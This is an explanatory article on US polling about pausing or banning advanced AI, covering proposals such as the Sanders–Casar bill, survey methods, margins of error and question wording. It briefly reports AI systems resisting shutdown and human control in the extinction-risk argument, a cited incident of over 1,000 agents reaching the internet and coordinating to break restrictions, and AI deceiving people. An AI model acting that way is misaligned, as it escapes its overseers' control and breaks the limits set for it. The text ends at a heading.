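# Public opinion on pausing advanced AI, and how citizens learn of the extinction risk that AI companies acknowledge

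## What does "pausing AI" mean, and how do polls measure support for it?

Pausing AI means temporarily halting the development of AI systems more capable than those that already exist. The proposal concerns advanced AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. A handful of companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Supporters of a pause want these companies to stop until someone can show that the next systems will be safe. Some supporters fear that AI could kill all humans, a danger known as extinction risk, and leaders at several of the companies have voiced the same fear. Pollsters have asked the public about a pause since 2023, and their figures for support differ widely, partly because they ask about different proposals under similar names.

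The argument for extinction risk starts with AI companies' attempts to build systems that match and then exceed people at intellectual work, including AI research. Such a system could help design its successor, so progress might speed up sharply and lead to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intended. Whatever its goals, it could achieve them more reliably if it controlled more resources and people could not switch it off, so it might act against human control without any malice. People could then die because they stood in the way, or as a side effect. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers reject the argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds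 that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, and others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. In 2023 some critics called the idea science fiction because they expected human-level AI to be very far off, but progress since then has weakened that objection.

### The 2023 letter

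The idea of a pause reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

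The open letter asked for a narrower pause than much of the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that most AI research would continue, that products already on the market would stay there, and that very few developers could train a model covered by the pause anyway. It proposes the amount of computation in a training run as a workable test of whether a model is "more powerful", and concedes that the wider rules the institute hoped for would take longer than six months.

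Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Some people maliciously added others' names to the early list before the institute could check them.

No pause followed. The companies spent heavily on training larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thought the letter asked for too little and argued for an indefinite halt.

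### Pause, ban, slowdown, mandatory standards

A six-month pause and an indefinite one are very different requests, and politicians, researchers and companies have since proposed others. Most poll questions about a pause concern one of four proposals, which differ in what would stop, who would have to stop, and until when.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI, while existing systems stay in use. The halt applies to the few developers at the frontier and ends on a set date or, more often, once they or a regulator have met a stated condition, such as proof of safety. The 2023 letter set a minimum term. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 set a condition instead. According to its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced AI development would stop until a new federal regulator was running and had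 established rules and a process for reviewing models.

A ban prohibits building a whole class of AI, with no fixed end. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, distinguishes the same bill's permanent ban on superintelligence from its temporary pause on advanced AI. The ban would apply to every person and organisation, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Its reach depends on the definition of superintelligence, which for Sanders and Casar is any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a lower bar than exceeding people at nearly all tasks, and it could cover systems much closer to today's. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

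Some proposed bans could be lifted if certain conditions were met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence that governments would lift only after there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Because the prohibition has no end date and both conditions are demanding, it falls somewhere between a permanent ban and a very long pause.

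In a slowdown, development continues at a reduced pace. A slowdown can still have a target date. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by making companies disclose more, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Other calls leave the timing open. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) described as asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The statement did not commit signatories to slowing down now. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and urged the top US companies to cooperate on a slowdown.

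Mandatory standards are safety and security measures that the law requires of companies building the most capable models. They let development continue and have no end date. The standards in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), included safeguards against the use of AI to make bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Amodei had proposed something similar that month, with required testing and a government power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a block would stop only one model at one company. The Sanders–Casar bill would also impose standards after its pause, when advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti reported. Someone who supports "the bill" may therefore have a ban, a pause or a system of approvals in mind.

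Companies, journalists and pollsters often use these terms loosely. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal, which combines two proposals. Fortune called the 2023 request a pause, a moratorium and, in the web address of its story, a "ban". The AI Policy Institute asked respondents about a "ban" on systems more powerful than today's that would last only until research proved them safe, which is a pause by the definitions above. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 poll, reported as its main finding that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, so counting supporters of a slowdown as supporters of a pause would reverse the result.

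Other polls, such as AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), measure opinion about the pace of AI development rather than support for a proposal. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might favour any of the four measures, or none of them.

### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it, and the best way to choose that part is at random. In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection, because the pollster draws from something close to a complete list, such as home addresses or the voter rolls. For one poll on AI, Fox News drew registered voters from a national voter file. Interviewers reached 751 by phone, and another 250 answered online after a text message. Some organisations recruit a standing panel by random selection and survey it repeatedly. The Annenberg Public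 Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 1,320 US adults on such a panel, surveyed in June and July 2026.

An opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, is cheaper and faster to use than a probability sample. The AI Policy Institute used such panels to reach 1,007 likely voters in two days. But nobody knows the chance that a given voter is in the pool, and people who join survey panels may differ from those who don't. Probability samples have a milder version of this problem, because many of the people selected refuse to take part.

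Pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample. The pollster counts each of their answers twice, and each of the others a little less than once. AP-NORC (2026) weights its sample to match government figures on age, gender, region, race and education, and the result of the 2024 presidential election. CBS News (2026), whose polls YouGov conducts online, weighted by similar factors in May 2026. Its weights ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so some respondents counted fifty times as much as others.

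Weighting can correct a sample only for traits that the pollster measures and has a population target for. Polls about AI may miss one relevant trait, which is experience with AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. An online panel with too many heavy users would therefore understate concern about AI, even with the right mix of ages and voters. Neither CBS News nor the AI Policy Institute lists AI use among its weighting variables.

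Then there is chance. Two random samples from the same population will give slightly different answers, and the margin of error describes how large such differences tend to be. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

The 0.25 comes from an evenly split question, where the share on each side is 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An even split has the most uncertainty, so the formula gives the widest margin for any result in the poll. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For 2,064 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064) ≈ 0.0216, or ±2.2 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

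Two polls from 2026 each surveyed 2,064 US adults but reported different margins of error. The London firm Public First conducted one online for the news outlet Politico in September and reported a margin of ±2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News and YouGov conducted the other in May and reported ±2.7 points.

The gap comes from weighting. When some answers count for much more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people and so varies more by chance. The factor by which weighting increases the variance is called the design effect. Statisticians often approximate it as 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and multiply the simple margin by its square root. CBS News gives a mean weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the design effect is 1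 + 0.64 = 1.64, and the margin is 2.16 × √1.64, or about 2.8. The published 2.7 suggests that the standard deviation was a little under 0.8 before rounding. With either margin, the 2,064 interviews provide about as much information as 1,300 equally weighted ones.

Public First's ±2.2 is what the simple formula gives, with no allowance for weighting. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also reports the simple figure, although its pollster weighted the sample. Comparing reported margins with the simple formula shows how much allowance each pollster made:

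| Poll | Respondents | Simple margin | Reported margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 (implied) |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 (implied) |
| CBS News/YouGov, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | 1.6 (implied) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | 1.7 (stated) |
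| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.8 (implied) |

So a poll with a smaller reported margin of error is not always more precise. If Public First's weights were as uneven as YouGov's, the range around the 48% who backed a pause in its poll would be about 45% to 51%, rather than the 46% to 50% implied by the published margin. This difference is modest for a whole sample but matters more for subgroups. The AI Policy Institute's smallest subgroups have roughly 200 people, so their margin is about ±7 points by the simple formula and above ±9 with the design effect of the full sample.

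Even a correctly calculated margin of error covers only sampling error. CBS News warns that its own margin leaves out bias in who joins the panel and who answers a particular survey. The problem is worse for opt-in panels, because the formula assumes random selection and pollsters can only hope that weighting makes up for its absence. The AI Policy Institute tested its method in 2023 by paying YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and the results were close. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the two could share the same bias.

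The margin of error also leaves out the effect of how a question is asked. Fox News notes with its results that question wording and order can influence them, and this influence can be far larger than sampling error. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with safety rules, 38% chose the identically worded ban. That 19-point drop is more than four times the poll's margin of error.

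## How many Americans support a pause?

American support for halting the development of advanced AI ranged from 30% to 68% in polls from 2025 and 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% support when it asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 30% support when respondents chose among four options. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported 64%, and a poll for Politico also fell within the range. CBS News found that most Americans would slow development but not stop it.

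| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (pollster: Bryson Gillette) | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, by text message and online panel | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Same survey | Same | Same | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% say never (30%) or only once it is proven safe and controllable (34%) |
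| Data for Progress | Released September 9, 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico (pollster: Public First) | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
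| CBS News | Published September 18, 2026 | Adults | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Most would slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | Which of four options comes closest to your view of what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The four polls from 2026 all date from the same month, so a long-term shift in opinion cannot explain the differences between them.

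### Two findings of 64%

The Future of Life Institute's survey produced two 64% figures that are easy to confuse. The institute's summary reports that 64% want an immediate pause on advanced AI, and that 64% think superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never exist. The pollster's full report, which the institute also published, shows that these are answers to separate questions, and the match is a coincidence.

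For the first question, respondents rated several approaches to AI development, including an immediate pause, from strong support to strong opposition. For the second, they chose one view of how companies should develop "superhuman AI", if at all. The survey described this as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. When the pollster asked the same about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts, 17% said companies should never develop it and 40% said they should do so only after it is proven safe and controllable.

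Only the first question measures support for a pause. A person could want superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe and still be happy for companies to keep improving their models until they are nearly superhuman. The 30% who said "never" want a ban, which goes much further than a pause.

Even the first 64% needs careful reading, because respondents could support as many of the approaches as they liked. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support. The two shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both halting development and continuing it slowly. Some of them may have thought of a pause as the first stage of strict regulation, and others may have approved of anything that sounded cautious. Support also overlapped among people who work in AI or machine learning, where 52% supported unrestricted development but even more supported heavy regulation.

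The 64% is the share of adults who find a pause acceptable, which is weak evidence of how many prefer one. In the full sample, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, followed by regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and then regulation like that of software. All three were more popular than a pause.

The sponsor also matters, because the Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter and campaigns for limits on AI. Its survey described to respondents both large benefits and serious risks of each technology, so the introduction was not one-sided. But after reading it, respondents had thought about superhuman AI for longer than most people would in daily life.

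### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Data for Progress found slightly more support, 68%, for a bill that goes further, combining a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Because one question covered both, the poll doesn't show how many people support each. Some respondents may have accepted the pause to get the ban, and others may have opposed the bill because they disliked one part of it.

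Respondents were also judging a bill that nobody outside Congress had been able to read. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, but the full text was not yet out, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that day. Data for Progress released its result on September 9, two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill.

Published descriptions of the bill differ on what counts as superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It adds a second test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Cappelletti, reporting for the Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, described the first test as exceeding human ability rather than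 matching it. The earlier announcement from Sanders's office also listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. According to the summary, a regulator would instead supervise the removal of that capability.

These differences affect what the 68% means. Common Dreams described the target as programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The sponsors' summary could also cover a program that only does most office work as well as a person. Many people who would prohibit the first kind might hesitate to prohibit the second.

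The regulator would be a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. It would monitor the most capable systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. The sponsors' summary gives no end date for the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department and agree on its rules.

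Individuals who broke the law could face prison terms, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls.

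Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies have already lost control of some of their systems. In their announcement, they cite an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when the sponsors unveiled it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". People in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), so the permanent ban was the more unusual part of the bill.

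The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, because Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, as Cappelletti reported. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Support when there is an alternative

Politico's poll asked respondents to weigh a pause against continued development. It found that 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, as The Express Tribune reported. The remaining 21% took neither side. Among those who chose a side, 61% preferred the pause, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's 64%. Much of the difference between 48% and 64%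 may therefore come from undecided respondents.

The Politico question had no middle option, though. Someone who wanted development to continue at a slower pace had to choose a pause, choose continued development or decline to pick. The Express Tribune described the result as support for "slowing" AI, but respondents had backed a pause.

Quinnipiac did offer a middle option, that companies should slow down, and it was the most popular of the four at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and the other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion. Support for stopping was less than half of what the Future of Life Institute had found, even though Quinnipiac's condition for resuming work was milder. A company might be able to evaluate a system's safety long before it could prove the system safe.

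Quinnipiac's 30% is 18 points below Politico's result from less than two weeks earlier. Chance cannot account for a gap this large, since Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). More likely, many people who accept a pause would be satisfied with a slowdown. The CBS News result also supports this explanation.

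### Who supports a pause

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support a pause, but the parties are closer than on many issues. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill. The parties were nine points apart on a bill from two of the most progressive members of Congress. If each party's voters made up about a third of the sample, that gap has a margin of error of at least ±6 points, so the true difference could be small.

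The gap was wider in Politico's poll, where 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Each candidate won close to half the vote, so their supporters together would average about 51%, but the figure for all adults was 48%. People who voted for neither candidate must therefore have been less keen on a pause or less sure of their answer.

A general question about speed produced the largest gap between the parties. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults in late September whether AI is developing too fast, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was. Oddly, the parties differed more over this mild complaint than over a bill with prison terms. This may be because the Data for Progress question described specific safeguards, which appeal to both sides, while answers about the pace of AI may also reflect views about business or about Trump,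 who opposes slowing down. The polls differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

AI is not yet a clearly partisan issue. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Axios observed that Sanders's position does not fit the usual left-right divide, and that he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centers. Republican voters who support a pause disagree with the president, but they may not see the issue as partisan.

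The best evidence on sex and age comes from the Future of Life Institute's question about superhuman AI, so it concerns a ban or a conditional halt more than a pause on today's work. Women made up 55% of those who thought companies should never build such AI, or should build it only after proof of safety. Since about 51% of US adults are women, roughly 69% of women and 59% of men held one of these views. The difference was larger among the roughly 16% of adults who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, two-thirds of whom were men.

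Older people were more cautious than younger ones. Adults aged 55 and over made up 45% of those who would forbid superhuman AI or make it wait, but a little under 40% of the adult population. By the same kind of estimate, about three-quarters of them held that view, compared with somewhat under 60% of younger adults. This age gap may have raised the Data for Progress figure a little, because likely voters tend to be older than other adults. The enthusiasts skewed young, with 39% under 35, but only about one in five people in that age group was an enthusiast.

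The pollster's report ranks the approaches that each group supported most. An immediate pause ranked second among people with household incomes below $50,000, and third among women and among people without a college degree. It was not in the top three for men, richer households or college graduates. The rankings do not show how far apart the groups were.

The survey also tested what people knew, by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. The more people got right, the more cautious they were about superhuman AI:

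| Score on AI capabilities | Share of sample | Never build superhuman AI, or only once proven safe | Develop it normally or as fast as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 64% | 15% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 49% | 23% |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to be less cautious. Among the enthusiasts, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI every day. The test may partly explain this contradiction, because it counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People already worried about AI would be more likely to choose those answers, so the pattern does not establish that learning about AI makes people cautious.

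High scorers most preferred regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and an immediate pause was not among their top three approaches. Low scorers ranked a pause second, even though fewer of them objected to building superhuman AI. Wanting to delay superhuman AI is evidently a different opinion from wanting to stop all advanced development now, and is held by different people.

### A majority for slower development

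Support for a slower pace is much more consistent across polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll with a sample from a randomly recruited panel. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% chose one of the two most cautious options. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed.

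Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down, and many Americans take it seriously. Claims Journal noted that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% put safety before innovation, but that it was unclear how they would rank China against safety. A Fox News poll in December 2025 had come closer to comparing the two. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 80% of registered voters favoured a careful approach that manages AI's risks, while 20% favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. However, it is easy to agree with being "careful", and the question did not mention the possible drawbacks.

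The highest figure for any kind of halt has a similar problem. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Respondents could only agree or disagree, and many may have thought of this as an ordinary safety requirement rather than a reason to stop work now.

A large majority of Americans would like AI development to go more slowly. Support for a full stop ranges from under a third to about two-thirds, depending on how the question is asked. About 30% choose a stop when a slowdown is also an option, and about twice as many accept one when asked only whether they support it.

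## Why do polls on a pause disagree so much?

Polls on a pause disagree mainly because pollsters offer people different choices. The clearest example is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, which included the same temporary ban on more powerful AI in two questions. The ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards.

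### One ranking, two results

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording. The "ban" was a pause that would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and AI companies would face no new rules. "Regulatory guardrails" meant mandatory standards for the most advanced models. Standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.

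Someone who likes standards best, a pause second and no regulation least would choose a pause when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is standards, without changing their mind. Each answer shows only whether they prefer a pause to the alternative offered, not how much they like it.

Many voters must think this way. Support for the pause fell 42 points, or two-thirds, between the two questions. Even if everyone who was unsure in the second question had backed the pause in the first, at least 29% of voters chose the pause over no regulation and then chose standards over the pause.

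The three results give an estimate of voters' full rankings if we leave out those who were unsure and assume that nobody likes standards least, since standards fall between the other two options in strictness. The 24% who chose a pause over standards must then like a pause best, and the 9% who chose no regulation over standards must like no regulation best. 21% chose no regulation over a pause. This includes the 9%, so the other 12% put standards first and a pause last. The remaining 55% put standards first and a pause second.

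| Ranking, from most to least preferred | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Standards, pause, no regulation | 55% |
| Pause, standards, no regulation | 24% |
| Standards, no regulation, pause | 12% |
| No regulation, standards, pause | 9% |

On these estimates, a pause is the first choice of 24% of voters, but 79% prefer it to no regulation. A pollster could report either number as "support for a pause".

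The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. That seems right, but the Institute's other question may understate support for a pause. Under the standards option, models "would have to incorporate guardrails", including ones that stop AI from evading human control. Many supporters of a pause want one because they doubt that anybody can build such guardrails yet. A voter who believed the description could choose standards and expect to get that safety without a pause.

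### Agreeing with a statement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* recounts how Hill and Roberts measured it in 2023 by randomly giving people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions, which would produce the same result if answers reflected only beliefs. They found that the bias inflated estimates of how many people believe conspiracy theories, in some cases by 50% or more.

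In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of voters agreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait until companies can control it, but only 21% chose a pause over standards a few questions later. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, may help explain the gap. People could also consistently agree with the statement and reject the pause, because the statement covered only smarter-than-human AI. The institute did not test the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build such AI before they can control it, so nobody knows how much of the 82% is due to acquiescence.

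The habit can't explain everything. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters about prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. Between 76% and 85% agreed with four other statements about human control in the same set. Respondents were evidently less sure about the prohibition than about, for example, having a way to shut AI down.

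Careless answers make the problem worse. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* traced one earlier finding to inattentive and fraudulent respondents on a low-quality panel, and concluded that attention checks do not fully solve this. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels and gave less weight to people who failed such checks, so its results may still include some careless agreement.

### Arguments against a pause

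Support for a policy can fall when the question mentions the harm it might cause. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* (2020) gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%.

Tests on a pause have found much smaller effects. In April 2023 YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 US adult citizens one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first included no arguments. The second mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the 2023 letter and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third added critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. YouGov had already used the second wording in a poll of 20,810 adults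 earlier that month.

| Poll, April 2023 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Supporters only | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | Supporters only | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | Both sides | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Both sides, more evenly | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but its test could have missed a moderate one. Each version went to only about 333 people, so the difference between two versions has a margin of error of nearly ±8 points. The critics' argument was also vague compared with a mention of thousands of casualties.

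Support fell from 69% to 61% between YouGov's two polls, the largest change in its results, even though the wording was identical. Question order is one possible cause, but the second poll had just asked about AI ending humanity, which one might expect to raise support for a pause. Timing and the sample may have mattered more. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that both can strongly affect results.

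Rethink Priorities, a think tank, tried a more neutral wording on April 14, 2023. It gave all respondents this wording and compared their answers with YouGov's, so this was not a randomised test. The question said "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and it gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders" (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Elsey and Moss hoped this would put less pressure on respondents to give an expected answer.

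Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults from Prolific, a pool of people who take part in paid online studies. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each type of person would answer, and weighted these estimates to match the US adult population. They estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% would be neutral and 4% would answer "don't know". Opposition was about 1.5 times as common among men as among women, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every group they examined.

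The neutral wording or the sample may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked a very similar question and found 55% in favour.

People can also accept an objection and still want regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic AI proposals it tested. These results don't show how they would respond to a halt.

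### China

Competition with rivals such as China can appear on either side of a question. In December 2025 Fox News (2025) asked registered voters whether the top priority for US policy on AI development should be rapid advancement to keep a global lead "ahead of China and other nations" or careful development to address risks and effects within the United States. They chose careful development by 80% to 19%.

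The AI Policy Institute presented rivalry as a reason for restriction. It asked whether policy should prioritise keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, or giving developers the freedom to innovate. Respondents chose restriction by 71% to 17%. The more restrictive option won both times, but neither question was about a pause. Neither pollster tested a version that left out rivalry, so the results do not show how much it matters.

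Polls differ on which age groups favor caution. Elsey and Moss found that the oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause. Balara reported the opposite pattern in the Fox News poll, where voters under 30 were more likely to choose careful development and those 65 and over were more likely to choose speed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that adults 65 and over are more than twice as likely as those under 30 to consider it very or extremely important that the United States leads in AI, and that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think leadership is important. Mentioning China therefore probably moves some older and Republican voters towards speed, but most of them still chose caution in the Fox News poll.

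### "Until proven safe"

A condition such as "until proven safe" makes a halt harder to oppose, because anyone who says no may seem to favour building AI that nobody has shown to be safe. People also have to guess how long the halt would last, so someone who expects proof within six months and someone who expects it never to come can both say yes.

Much of the support for a pause probably depends on the condition that it would end once AI is proven safe. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% wanted to hold back superhuman AI, but more than half of them would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov asked about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and found 49% support and 25% opposition, according to AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts' description of the question mentions no such condition, but the word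 "enforced" may also have reduced support.

Many respondents may think of a requirement to prove AI safe as an ordinary rule for products. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by a progressive campaign group, 76% said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. That rule is not a pause, because companies could obey it and keep developing new models.

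### "Don't know"

Many people have no firm opinion on AI policy, and pollsters decide whether to offer them that answer. In the Fox News poll, 1% answered "don't know". The published results put that answer in brackets, which usually means interviewers accept it but do not offer it. Demand Progress asked adults to choose between more government oversight, even if AI progress is slower, and faster progress, even if there is less oversight. It also offered an "unsure" option, which 23% took.

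Two other polls offered a similar trade-off. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, while the other 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the government should focus on reviewing AI for safety or on helping companies develop it quickly.

| Poll | Caution | Speed | Unsure | Caution, among those who chose |
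|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 54% | 23% | 23% | 70% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | 23% | None reported | 77% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |

Support for caution varies by 26 points across these polls, but by only 11 when unsure respondents are excluded. More than half of the apparent disagreement comes from how the pollsters handled people without an opinion.

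### Descriptions of AI and of bills

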